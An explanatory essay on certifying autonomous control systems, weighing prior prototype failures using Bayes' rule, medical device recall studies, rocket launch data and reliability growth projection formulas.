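# How a history of failed prototypes should inform the certification of autonomous control systems

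## What is being certified, and what can a failed prototype tell us?

An autonomous control system senses its surroundings and controls a machine or process without moment-to-moment human command. Examples include driverless taxis, survey drones, robot lawnmowers, rocket guidance computers and the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. If such a system could hurt people, its developer usually needs certification before anyone may use it. Certification is an authority's decision, by certificate, licence or permit, that a system may go into use under stated conditions, much as a driving licence may require its holder to wear glasses.

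A system submitted for certification is rarely its developer's first attempt. The developer will usually have built and tested prototypes, some of which failed. An autonomous mower on sale in a shop, for example, may have had a predecessor that drove into a pond. Such a failure can expose a bad design or an incompetent developer. But developers also arrive at good designs by finding failures and fixing their causes, so a design that follows four failed prototypes may be good or bad.

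### Failures, faults and fixes

A failure is an event in which the system does not do what safety requires, for example when someone picks up the mower and the blade keeps turning. The fault is the defect that causes the failure, such as a tilt threshold that a programmer set too high. A fix is a change meant to remove the fault, in this case lowering the threshold, but it may not remove the fault or may introduce a new one.

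*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is the source of much of this vocabulary. It defines failure a little more broadly, as a departure from correct service. Two of its points bear on how to read a record. First, a system can meet its specification and still fail, because the specification did not capture what the system was for. For example, a mower specified to stop its blade at a tilt of thirty degrees meets its specification even if the blade keeps spinning when a child lifts it to twenty. Second, a fault can lie dormant until particular circumstances activate it.

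A fault can stay dormant for a very long time. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces figures that E. N. Adams compiled from problem reports on large IBM systems. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running, while about one in a hundred, or fewer, would cause one about every nineteen months. A list of observed failures is therefore a biased sample of a system's faults, because faults that often cause failures appear early and most of those that rarely cause failures never appear.

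Littlewood argues that software failures are uncertain because nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will next arrive, even though the program will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. Engineers express this uncertainty in one of two ways. For a system that acts only when called on, they use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when called on once. If the mower's blade keeps turning on one lift in a thousand, the pfd of the blade stop is 10⁻³. For a system that works continuously, they use the failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour, mile or flight, such as the number of times the mower strays off the lawn per hour of mowing.

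Authorities can require very high reliability. Littlewood gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as a requirement for aircraft flight control. For the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, the original target was a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴. The experts agreed that the evidence supported only 10⁻³, which proved sufficient when the safety of the whole plant was reassessed. Any such figure applies to a system in a particular environment. Littlewood points out that the same computer operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

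A safety case is the developer's argument that the numbers are good enough, together with the evidence for it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, taken from one of its defence standards, calls it "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The definition in BSI's *safety case* (2023), part of the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, is nearly identical but uses "acceptably safe", which better reflects what anyone can show. The mower's developer might argue that the blade will not cut anybody on a fenced private lawn, and offer test results in support, but that safety case would establish nothing about a public park. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to three failures: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of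 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

### What an earlier failure may be evidence of

Suppose an earlier prototype of the mower ran off the lawn. The most obvious concern is that the new version still has the fault, perhaps because it inherited the old steering code or because the developer treated a symptom and left the cause alone. This possibility should lower the certifier's confidence in the new version, but it concerns only one defect and can be checked. The certifier can ask for the diagnosis, the fix and a test that repeats the circumstances in which the prototype failed.

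The failure may instead show that the task is harder than anyone supposed. Perhaps no camera on the market can handle wet grass at dusk. Evidence for this kind of difficulty comes from experiments in which separate teams wrote programs to the same specification. The programs did not fail independently, which undermined the hope that a second could cover for the first. Littlewood gives two reasons. The first is that designers tend to make similar mistakes. The second, which holds even for teams that share nothing, is that some inputs are intrinsically difficult, and one version's failure on an input is a sign that the input is difficult.

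A calculation with invented figures shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose one situation in ten is hard, and any mower fails in a tenth of the hard situations and none of the easy ones. Each mower then fails in 1% of situations. If two mowers failed independently, both would fail in 0.01% of situations. But if the first has failed, the situation must be hard, so the second has a 10% chance of failing too. Joint failures therefore happen in 0.1% of situations, ten times as often. A certifier who suspects that a task is hard should lower confidence in every design that attempts it, including those from developers with clean records, and should want more tests in the hard situations.

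A third possibility is that the developer is weak. This is the broadest inference, because it extends to parts of the system that have never failed, and it needs the most care. Avižienis and colleagues note that development faults can come from design tools, test facilities and the physical world, as well as from human developers, some of whom may lack competence. A faulty compiler is little evidence that the team that bought it is weak. Littlewood adds that the quality of a development process is only weak evidence about the product. Little data connects particular processes with reliability in use, and even plentiful data would describe the average product of a process, not the one under examination.

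Littlewood is writing there about developers who offer good practice as proof of safety. He accepts that good practice is necessary for extremely reliable software but denies that anyone has shown it to be sufficient. If he is right, signs of good practice should raise a certifier's confidence very little, while clear signs of bad practice should lower it a good deal. A single failure is not a clear sign of bad practice, but four failures from unrelated causes, each of which an ordinary review would have caught, come much closer to being one.

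Finally, a failure may show that the test programme was good enough to find faults, which should move the certifier the other way. A developer who tests a robotic mower on a flooded lawn, with its camera blinded and a dog in its path, will record more failures than one who tests it only on a dry, rectangular lawn at noon. The best-known evidence for this is a 1998 case study by Fenton and Ohlsson, which *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* summarises. For two releases of a large commercial system, they compared the faults that testers found in each module before release with those that appeared afterwards. Almost all the faults found before release were in modules that showed almost none in operation. This suggests that a high count of early faults was more likely a sign of extensive testing than of poor quality.

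Later studies found the opposite. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, repeated the analysis on five releases of a telephone-exchange product and compared their results with those of the original study and an earlier replication. The table gives the share of pre-release faults that were in modules with no faults after release. A high figure means that modules with many faults before release tended to have none afterwards.

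| Study | Share of early faults in modules that later gave no trouble |
|---|---|
| Fenton and Ohlsson, two releases | 93%, 77% |
| First replication, three projects | 36%, 29%, 13% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues, five releases | 26%, 10%, 3%, 25%, 2% |

In the replications, modules that were faulty early mostly stayed faulty. Galinac Grbac and colleagues had no data from operation and counted only the faults found in tests at the customer's site, but operational faults could only have lowered their percentages further. One explanation is that some modules are central to the architecture and remain prone to faults throughout their life. Another is the amount of testing, which neither the original study nor the first replication measured. Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite work by Wu and others in which two successive projects by the same developers gave inconsistent results because effort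 in review and testing was uneven. These findings concern modules within a product, not successive prototypes, so they apply to prototypes only by analogy. Still, they suggest that a certifier can learn little from a count of failures without knowing how hard the developer looked for them. It also matters who found the failures, because one that the developer provoked on a test track is evidence that the tests work, whereas one that a customer discovered shows that the tests missed something.

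### Putting numbers on a record

These considerations pull in different directions, and a certifier needs some way of weighing them. The usual tool is Bayes' rule, which relates the probability that an assessor holds before taking new evidence into account, the prior, to the probability afterwards, the posterior. It is simplest in terms of odds, that is, the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) has the example of a racehorse at 7 to 5 to win, which has a 7 in 12 chance of winning. For a design that has just passed a test, the rule is:

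odds of "safe" after the test = odds of "safe" before it × (chance that a safe design passes ÷ chance that an unsafe design passes)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If safe and unsafe designs pass a test equally often, the ratio is one, and the result gives the assessor no evidence about whether a design is safe.

In "The Ultimate Computer", a 1968 episode of *Star Trek*, a computer called the M-5 takes control of a starship. Its four predecessors, M-1 to M-4, were "not entirely successful", according to the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha. Suppose a certifier counts all four as unsafe and has no other evidence. If comparable systems existed, the certifier would start from their base rate, or how often they had failed. Without a base rate, a traditional choice is Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, as stated in *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989), the probability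 of success on the next trial after r successes in m trials is (r + 1)/(m + 2). With no successes in four trials, the rule gives the fifth prototype a 1 in 6 chance of being safe.

Suppose the fifth prototype passes a test that 95% of safe designs and 20% of unsafe designs would pass. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, so the odds that the prototype is safe rise from 1:5 to 4.75:5, and the probability rises from 17% to about 49%. Equivalently, of 600 such prototypes, 100 would be safe and 500 unsafe. Of these, 95 safe ones and 100 unsafe ones would pass, so 95 of the 195 that passed would be safe. An assessor who ignored the history and started at 50% would arrive at 83% from the same test result.

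The gap between 49% and 83% is due entirely to the four failures, and its size depends on assumptions that are easy to dispute. Laplace's rule treats every possible success rate as equally likely at the outset, a premise Bayes himself came to doubt, according to his friend Richard Price. In effect, the rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Adding two of each makes the starting chance 1 in 4 and the final figure 61%; adding half of each gives 1 in 10 and about 35%. With only four prototypes to count, the result depends a good deal on the assessor's starting point.

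The 20% is also open to argument. If the developer had used the same test on all four earlier prototypes and it had caught them all, Laplace's rule would put its chance of catching the next unsafe one at 5 in 6. An unsafe design would then pass about 17% of the time, and the posterior would rise slightly, to 53%. The earlier failures would therefore be slight evidence for the test as well as evidence against the design. However, an unsafe prototype that passed the test might never have been recorded as unsafe, which would make the test look better than it is.

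The example also leaves out the fixes made between prototypes. Zabell explains that the rule assumes independent trials and ignores the order of results, so four failures followed by a success count the same as a success followed by four failures. But the order matters if a developer diagnosed and repaired four faults before the success. The rule also ignores differences between versions. It treats the five prototypes as five trials of the same system, although the fifth may share most of its design with the fourth or almost none of it. How much the results for one version should count as evidence about another depends on how much of their design they share.

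Repeating a test provides less evidence when the results are dependent. If the fifth prototype passed the same kind of test twice more and the results were independent, the probability that it is safe would rise from 49% to 82% and then to 96%. But if unsafe designs pass because the test never creates the situation in which they are dangerous, they will pass every time, and the probability would stay at 49%. Most real tests fall somewhere in between, so a certifier has good reason to prefer a second test that differs from the first.

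## Do earlier failures predict later ones?

The ideal evidence would be records of the failed prototypes and later performance in use of many autonomous control systems. The closest studies follow medical devices, rockets and weapons. Some of these products contain control software, but the studies mostly count all failures together.

### Medical devices and their predecessors

Most medical devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), after the section of the law that sets it out. The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate, rather than proving from scratch that it is safe. The predicate may be a competitor's product. Because each device has at least one named predicate, researchers can check whether devices with recalled predicates are more likely to be recalled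 themselves. In a recall, the manufacturer withdraws or corrects a device. The FDA puts a recall in Class I, its most serious category, when the device could well cause serious injury or death.

Kushal Kadakia, Harlan Krumholz and colleagues made such a check in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023). They studied the 156 devices on the 510(k) route that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. They identified predecessors for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had a predecessor with a Class I recall. Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had served as predecessors for 265 newer devices. Devices with a recalled predecessor were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as matched controls (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

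Even the bottom of that interval is a large effect, but its meaning is less clear. The researchers counted any Class I recall of the newer device, whatever its cause, so a device with a bad battery counts as a repeat of a predecessor with bad software. They followed each family for only one generation, as César Caraballo of the Yale School of Medicine told Yale Daily News (2023). According to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*, only about a quarter of the predecessors had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next device. In many cases, the reviewer therefore had no recall to consider, and a single discovery, such as a defect in a shared component, could have led to both recalls.

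On the same day, Alexander Everhart and colleagues published a broader study of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Herper (2023), in *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, reports that they used language-processing software to identify the records, and that 4,007 of the devices had recalls. According to MedTech Dive, devices that cited predecessors with three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled. This association is much weaker than a sixfold one, probably in part because Everhart's team also counted Class II recalls, which are less serious and far more common.

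Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, reports that only 6.1% of the study's 4,007 recalled devices cited a predecessor that had also been recalled. A certifier who watched only for recalled predecessors would have missed about 94% of the recalls. A failed predecessor can still be a warning sign, even though most failures occur without one.

Recalls also cluster in particular devices. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, 510(k) devices had a 12.6% chance of being recalled within nine years, but 31.9% of those recalled were recalled more than once. Healio (2024) reports that of 157 heart and circulatory devices with a Class I recall, 26.8% had several. Some of these repeats may concern one fault that the manufacturer uncovered in stages.

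### Inherited faults and dangerous products

A device and its predecessor usually do the same job, and some jobs are more dangerous than others. This alone can make a device more likely to be recalled if its predecessor was. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an official category contains 2,000 devices. A hundred keep patients alive, and each of these has a 20% chance of a serious recall. The other 1,900 do less critical jobs, and each has a 1% chance. Every device has one successor of the same kind, with the same chance of recall, and no fault passes from a device to its successor.

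| Kind of device | Number | Expected recalls | Expected recalls among successors of recalled devices | Expected recalls among successors of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-sustaining | 100 | 20 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| Other | 1,900 | 19 | 0.2 of 19 | 18.8 of 1,881 |
| All | 2,000 | 39 | 4.2 of 39 (10.7%) | 34.8 of 1,961 (1.8%) |

The successors of recalled devices are six times as likely to be recalled, although by construction they inherit no faults. This is because devices that have been recalled are more likely to be of the dangerous kind. Matching removes the effect only if the paired devices are alike in everything that affects hazard, including whether they are life-sustaining and any differences that nobody records.

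Real differences between products can be this large. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* also covers the higher-risk devices that need full approval instead of 510(k) clearance. Their probability of a Class I recall within nine years was 5.8%, compared with 0.9% for 510(k) devices. Even within one specialty, *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* gives recall rates of 14.6% for implants and fixation devices (six out of 41) and 4.1% for lasers and similar equipment. Kadakia's team avoided the first difference by studying only 510(k) devices, but differences between types of device within that group could account for some of their sixfold figure.

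The two explanations have different consequences for a certifier. A developer can remove an inherited fault, but if the whole kind of product is dangerous, most of the danger remains after one fault is removed. The certifier should then be just as strict with rival products whose predecessors have clean records, as it should when the task is hard.

### The FDA's position on recalled predecessors

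The FDA rejected the criticism. In a statement printed in The Hill, it said that it takes steps to keep a device off the market if the device relies on a recalled predecessor and has not adequately addressed the root cause of the recall. These steps can include refusing clearance. This test is sensible because it depends on whether the cause was fixed, not on the recall alone. Kadakia's results suggest that reviewers may not always apply it successfully, but the study cannot confirm this because it does not compare the causes of recalls.

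Herper reports that the FDA also compared the number of recalls, fewer than 150 in five years, with the more than 120,000 devices that have used the 510(k) route. This makes the FDA's record look better than it is, because at the rate of about 3,000 devices a year that Schmitt gives, 120,000 devices would take forty years to accumulate. Still, serious recalls are rare. If the ordinary risk is 0.9% over nine years, a risk 6.4 times as high is about 6%, so about 94% of devices with recalled predecessors would have no serious recall in that time. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research and a critic of the practice, told Herper that the problem is nevertheless "relatively easy to identify", and she is right that a reviewer can check for a recall with little effort.

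Eric Henry, an adviser at a law firm, made two further objections to Schmitt. He said that manufacturers correct recalled devices, so a device still on sale is safe again by the time someone cites it. This assumes that the corrections work, which is in doubt. He also said that the recall of a newer device may result from a later change unrelated to its predecessor. Cardiovascular Business' *How the FDA’s approval process puts the safety of heart patients* gives this some support. It reports that recalls of high-risk devices are much more likely when the FDA has accepted modifications to the original approval, although a device with problems is also more likely to need modifying.

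Federal law forbids a manufacturer to rely on a predecessor that the FDA removed from the market or that a court found to be adulterated or misbranded. It does not forbid relying on one that its maker recalled voluntarily, and most recalls are voluntary. The FDA's draft *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) would discourage some of these choices. It recommends a predecessor that passed well-established tests, has performed as expected in use, has no unresolved safety problem arising from its design or use, and has had no design-related recall. The draft deliberately limits the recall criterion to design. A catheter whose tip breaks because of a change in the manufacturing process may still have a sound design, but if the designers chose an inadequate material, a successor may well repeat the mistake. The draft adds that a design-related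 recall may mean that the manufacturer did not properly carry out its own design checks, which would be a reason to doubt the developer as well as the device.

A manufacturer that can find no better predecessor may still use one with a design-related recall, but it should disclose the recall and describe the tests that address its cause. In one of the draft's examples, the maker of a bone-measuring device does this because only one suitable predecessor exists.

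These recommendations are still a draft, which the FDA's page marks "not for implementation". FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* places them on the "Under Construction" list, for documents the agency intends to develop as resources permit. According to the same document, the agency has committed to act on 80% of its drafts within three years after comments close. For this draft, the three years end in December 2026.

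A ban on recalled predecessors could also do harm if it pushed manufacturers to cite newer devices with little history. Everhart's team found that devices citing newer predecessors had more recalls than those citing older ones. According to MedTech Dive, his team concluded that regulators would have to weigh several factors before changing the requirements, whereas Kadakia's called for stronger safeguards.

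### Other warning signs before approval

If a predecessor's record fails to predict most recalls, other information available before approval might predict them. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*, looked for such information in 193 high-risk devices that the FDA fully approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35.2% had a serious recall and 10.4% had a Class I recall. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that most characteristics of the devices, their trials and their approvals were not significantly associated with recalls.

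There were exceptions. Class I recalls affected 23.3% of devices that support or sustain life and 4.5% of the others. They also affected 33.3% of devices approved on trials with a single group of patients and no controls, compared with 6.3% of devices whose trials had a concurrent control group. With only twenty devices in the Class I group, the study could easily have missed moderate effects. It also does not contradict Kadakia's finding, because the characteristics Craven describes do not include recalls of earlier versions.

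In 71.7% of the recalls, the cause dated from before the FDA approved the device, and the most common kind of cause was a problem of design or selection. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, while the main trials had followed patients for a median of six to nine months. The trials were too short, or included too few patients, to reveal most of these faults.

Medical devices that use AI may give a certifier more evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that most recalls of these devices came soon after clearance, and that most involved products without clinical validation. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 such devices and similarly found that recalls were more common where information about clinical studies was missing.

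### New rockets and weapons

Rocket versions are easier to tell apart, because every launch has a date, a vehicle and an outcome. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) counted the first two flights of new launch vehicles from 1980 to 2017. They treated a rocket as new if it had a new design or if its developer had significantly changed an existing model, such as by fitting a different engine. Of the 151 flights, 15 failed. That is a failure probability of about 1 in 10, with 5th and 95th percentile bounds of 1 in 16 and 1 in 7.

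This figure covers only experienced developers. Cross and Vesely left out any developer that had not yet made five successful launches, so a company's first attempts are excluded. SpaceX, for example, first appears with version 1.1 of its Falcon 9. Developers that failed early and gave up never appear. The rate for beginners is presumably higher, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has a separate table for them.

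Among these experienced developers, failures became rarer as a vehicle made more flights, and after about ten flights they no longer followed a pattern. For an illustrative new rocket, Cross and Vesely estimate a failure probability of 13.4% on the first flight, 7% after one success and 1.3% after ten, assuming no failures along the way. The study does not test whether a failure of one version predicts a failure of the next, but it suggests that a good record counts for less when the design changes, since developers with at least five earlier successes still failed on a tenth of their early flights. A good record may count for least with control software. In the same illustration, the new rocket gets credit for earlier flights of its old solid motors and upper-stage engines, but none for its avionics (onboard electronics), because the software will be unique to that rocket.

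The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) considers 52 major defence systems on which the Pentagon's testing office reported to Congress between 2006 and 2011. Half missed their reliability requirements, but all 52 went into full-rate production. The Department of Defense had generally relied on testing to improve systems that started with low reliability. The council's panel generally traced poor reliability in operational tests to shortfalls in the earliest development tests.

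Programmes that began with poor reliability often still had it after years of finding and fixing faults. Measuring how strongly a bad start predicts a bad finish would require knowing how many programmes began badly and recovered. The panel also notes a difference in incentives that limits how far the result applies outside defence. A commercial manufacturer pays for poor reliability through warranty claims and lost sales, whereas in defence the government bears most of that risk because it commits to large purchases before the deficiencies are evident.

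### Whether organisations learn from failure

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found a more encouraging result in *Failing to Learn?* (2010), a study of organisations that launch rockets into orbit. They analysed more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. The more failures an organisation had experienced, the less likely its later launches were to fail. Past successes brought little significant improvement. Using a statistical model rather than direct measurements of knowledge, Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures and 34% of what they had learned from successes.

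Desai uses two space shuttle flights to illustrate how organisations learn more from failure than success, in *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010). On an Atlantis flight, a piece of insulation broke off and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and little investigation followed. When insulation broke off Columbia a few months later, the shuttle and its crew of seven were lost, and a major inquiry recommended 29 changes. This is less encouraging for prototypes, because many failures in testing are small, and Madsen and Desai found that organisations learn poorly from small failures and near misses.

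Bennett and Snyder (2017) later challenged the launch study's method in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*. They list the study among several that use a similar model, in which the chance of failure depends on the numbers of past successes and failures. When they fitted such a model to random data in which every attempt had the same 1% chance of failure, so that no learning could have taken place, the results still indicated strong learning from failure.

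Suppose an organisation's risk of failure never changes, and its launches are grouped by the number of failures before them. Each group is a run of successes that ends in a single failure, when the group's count of past successes is highest. In a model that compares launches with equal numbers of past failures, successes will therefore appear to make failure more likely. Because the overall risk is flat, the model offsets this false rise by estimating that each past failure reduces risk. The results look like complacency after success and learning after failure. Bennett and Snyder also point out that running totals of this kind make the usual tests of statistical significance unreliable. When they repeated the exercise on 1,000 random data sets, most of the results were statistically significant.

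They then analysed more than 111,000 liver transplants in the United States. Using the standard model, they again found learning from failure, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data. They found no learning when they instead tested whether a patient's death within a day of surgery affected the next operation at the same centre. After such a death, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was, if anything, 0.74 percentage points higher, against a baseline of 1.18%, though the estimate is imprecise. Deaths further back made no difference.

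This weakens Madsen and Desai's result without refuting it. Bennett and Snyder did not re-analyse the launches, and they accept that the controls in the published studies may reduce the problem. A transplant centre is also a poor comparison for a rocket maker, because its next patient arrives after nine days on average, while a rocket maker can stop flying until it has redesigned the part that broke. Even so, the 89% and 34% come from an extension of the suspect model, and a certifier should not rely on them. Nor should anyone assume that failure automatically leads to learning. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach conclude in their research review, *You Think Failure Is Hard*, that people find it difficult to learn from failure, partly because it threatens their self-esteem and partly because a failure carries less direct information than a success.

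### How far failure persists

Even if Madsen and Desai are right, their finding would be compatible with the one about medical devices, because the two studies make different comparisons. Kadakia's team compared products with other products, while Madsen and Desai asked whether organisations improved as their failures accumulated. A developer can improve after every failure and remain worse than its competitors. If a company cuts the share of outings on which its mowers leave the lawn from 20% to 10%, its new mower still strays five times as often as a rival's that strays on 2%. Certification depends on how safe the present version is, so evidence of improvement helps a developer only if the certifier also knows how safe the earlier version was and how much it has improved.

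The device and weapons records justify some suspicion of a version whose predecessors failed, especially if it keeps their design, does an equally dangerous job, or comes from a developer that loses little when its products fail. That suspicion should not usually lead a certifier to refuse the new version, because on the rough figures above, about 94% of devices with a recalled predecessor would go nine years without a serious recall of their own. The sixfold figure combines successors that removed their predecessor's fault with successors that kept it. A certifier who can find out whether the new version removed the fault should be considerably less worried if it did and more worried if it did not.

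## How much should a failure count once its cause has been fixed?

A failure whose cause has been fixed should usually still count, but less than in full. A developer may want to strike it from the record because the fault has gone, while a strict certifier may want to count it in full because the fix may not have worked and the system may contain other, undiscovered faults. Engineers have spent decades on methods for estimating the right weight. These are called reliability growth methods, after the fall in failure rate as a developer finds and removes faults in testing.

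### Growth curves

In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, studied the failure records of aircraft equipment that designers were still improving, including generators and jet engines. *Methodology for Evaluating Reliability Growth Programs of Discrete Systems* (Hall, 2008) describes his method. Duane divided the number of failures so far by the total hours of testing, then plotted this average failure rate against the hours on logarithmic axes. The points fell roughly on a straight line that sloped downwards.

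A straight line on such a graph means that the number of failures follows a power of the testing time. In 1974 Larry Crow built a statistical model on this observation, which engineers call Crow-AMSAA after him and a US Army analysis agency:

expected failures by time t = λtᵝ

Here λ sets the scale and β describes the trend. Failures arrive at a constant rate if β is 1, become rarer if it is below 1, and become more frequent if it is above 1. The failure rate at any moment is β times the average rate up to that moment.

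Suppose a prototype mower leaves the lawn ten times in its first 100 hours, and β is 0.6. With no improvement, it would leave the lawn about 100 times in 1,000 hours, but the model predicts about 40. By then the average over the whole test is one departure every 25 hours, while the current rate is one every 42 hours. Progress also slows down, and to halve the failure rate from there, the developer would have to extend the test to almost six times its length.

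The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for weapons programmes, says that one advantage of the reliability growth model it describes is that analysts keep every failure in the data. In one example, a subsystem fails 27 times in 900 hours, an average of once every 33 hours. Twenty of the failures come in the first 450 hours and only seven in the second 450. Based on this decline, the model estimates that the version at the end of the test fails once every 47 hours. The early failures still count, but their timing is also evidence that the system has improved.

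A curve of this kind can mislead, because the failure rate may fall for reasons other than design fixes. If testers move the mower from a rough field to a flat lawn halfway through the test, failures will become rarer even if the design hasn't changed. According to the handbook, the model is inaccurate when the tests do not reflect the intended use, and temporary fixes that won't be in the production version exaggerate the growth in reliability. The power law also predicts a failure rate close to zero if extended far enough, which cannot be right if the developer has decided to leave some faults unfixed.

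### Partial credit for a fix

A growth curve works best when the developer fixes each fault during the test, so that the later hours show whether the fixes worked. Developers often save their fixes for the end instead. The repaired version then has no record of its own, and an analyst has to project its failure rate from the old version's failures and an estimate of how good the fixes are. Hall traces the idea of partial credit for a fix to a 1964 paper by Corcoran, Weingarten and Zehna. Crow later developed a formula for systems that run continuously, which both Hall and the Department of Defense give:

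projected failure rate = A + Σ(1 − dᵢ)λᵢ + d̄h

A is the failure rate from faults the developer will not fix, for example because they lie in an off-the-shelf component. Each λᵢ is the rate at which one of the other faults caused failures before its fix. The fix effectiveness factor, dᵢ, is the fraction of that rate the fix removes. If a fault made the mower leave the lawn once every 100 hours and the fix has a factor of 0.7, the fault will still do so about once every 333 hours.

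In the last term, h is the rate at which new fixable faults were still appearing at the end of the test, and d̄ is the average effectiveness of the fixes. The analyst estimates h by multiplying β by the number of different fixable faults found, then dividing by the length of the test. This β describes only the first appearance of each fixable fault, so it may differ from the β for all failures.

An example shows why the last term is needed. Suppose a mower has ten faults, each of which causes a failure once in 10,000 hours on average. Together they cause one failure every 1,000 hours, so a test of 1,000 hours will typically reveal one of them. Fixing that fault prevents only a tenth of the mower's failures, even though it caused all the failures seen in the test. The test therefore gives a fair estimate of the combined failure rate but overestimates the rate of the fault that appeared by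 a factor of ten. As a result, the middle term of the formula gives too much credit for fixing that fault, and the last term takes back the part that belongs to faults nobody has seen.

Suppose a mower fails ten times in 1,000 hours. Two of the failures come from faults that the developer does not fix. The other eight each come from a different fault, and the developer fixes all eight faults at the end of the test with an effectiveness of 0.7. If β is 0.6, the projected rate is 0.002 + 0.0024 + 0.00336, or about 0.0078 failures per hour. The table compares this with other ways of treating the eight failures.

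| Treatment of the eight fixed failures | Failures per hour | Hours between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Count them in full | 0.0100 | 100 |
| Use the projection formula | 0.0078 | 129 |
| Reduce them by 70% and ignore unseen faults | 0.0044 | 227 |
| Delete them | 0.0020 | 500 |

In this example, each fixed failure counts for 0.72 of an unfixed one. The imperfect fix contributes 0.3 and the unseen faults contribute 0.42. Even if all eight fixes were perfect, the projected time between failures would rise only to 147 hours. Deleting fixed failures from the record is therefore a mistake even when every fix works.

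The result depends heavily on β. If new faults were appearing as fast at the end of the test as at the beginning, β would be 1 and each fixed failure would count in full, however good the fixes, because the eight faults would be a negligible fraction of those in the system. The assumed value of 0.6 may be too low. A developer who had found most of a system's faults would expect to see some of them more than once before fixing them, and none of these eight recurred. If the eight failures had come from four faults that each appeared twice, the same formula with the same β would give 164 hours. Repeated failures before a fix are therefore encouraging, because they suggest that a few faults cause most of the failures, whereas a repeat after the fix would show that the fix had failed.

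The Department of Defense works through a simulated example where the true failure rates are known. The system fails 42 times in 400 hours. Ten of the failures come from faults the developer does not fix, and 32 come from 16 faults the developer does fix. Deleting those 32 failures would give an estimate of 40 hours between failures, while the projection formula gives about 15. Even if the developer had found all hundred fixable faults in the system and fixed them with the average effectiveness of 0.7, it would have run for only about 20 hours between failures, half the estimate from deletion.

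### How well fixes work

The fix effectiveness factors are the least objective part of the calculation. According to the handbook, a fix rarely eliminates a fault's failure rate completely, and the factors vary with the technology and often rest largely on engineering judgement. Its examples use averages of 0.7 and 0.8, but these are illustrations that a certifier should not treat as measurements. In its guidance, the Pentagon's testing office asks programmes to justify the factors they assume in their test plans. This is sensible because the developer who made the fix is usually best placed to judge it, but also has an interest in a high figure.

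The judgement matters more when the same faults caused repeated failures. In the example with eight faults, lowering the factor from 0.9 to 0.5 would reduce the projected time between failures from 140 hours to 119, which is not a large change given the other uncertainties. If the same eight failures had come from two faults that each appeared four times, with β still at 0.6, the same change would reduce the projection from 258 hours to 152. A certifier should therefore look most closely at the fixes for faults that caused many failures. These fixes are also the easiest to check, because a frequent fault will soon recur if its fix did not work.

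The timing of a fix also affects how well it works. If the developer makes the fix early and keeps testing, further failures will reveal that it was ineffective or introduced a new fault, but no test checks a fix made after testing ends. The handbook therefore advises allowing for lower effectiveness when fixes come late. It also warns that a fix on a prototype may differ from the one that goes into production, in which case the production fix needs its own test. For example, a developer might stop a prototype mower from overheating by cutting a hole in its cover, then sell the production model with a quieter fan and no hole. The prototype's later success would be weak evidence that the fan prevents overheating.

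The projection formula assumes that fixes introduce no new faults, but Bishop (2013) notes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that they occasionally do. He suggests treating a new fault in the same piece of code as if the old one had survived, which amounts to assuming a less effective fix. This is reasonable if the new fault causes failures about as often as the old one. It could be badly wrong if a fix for a rare nuisance introduces a frequent or dangerous failure, so a certifier also needs to know which other functions the developer retested after the change.

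Even a perfect fix may prevent few failures, because some software faults cause failures far more often than others. Suppose a system has 300 faults in roughly the proportions of Adams's IBM records, so that 100 of them each cause a failure once in 5,000 years and three each cause one every 19 months. Together, the 100 would cause a failure every 50 years, and the three would cause one about every six months. Removing the three would prevent roughly 95 times as many failures as removing the 100.

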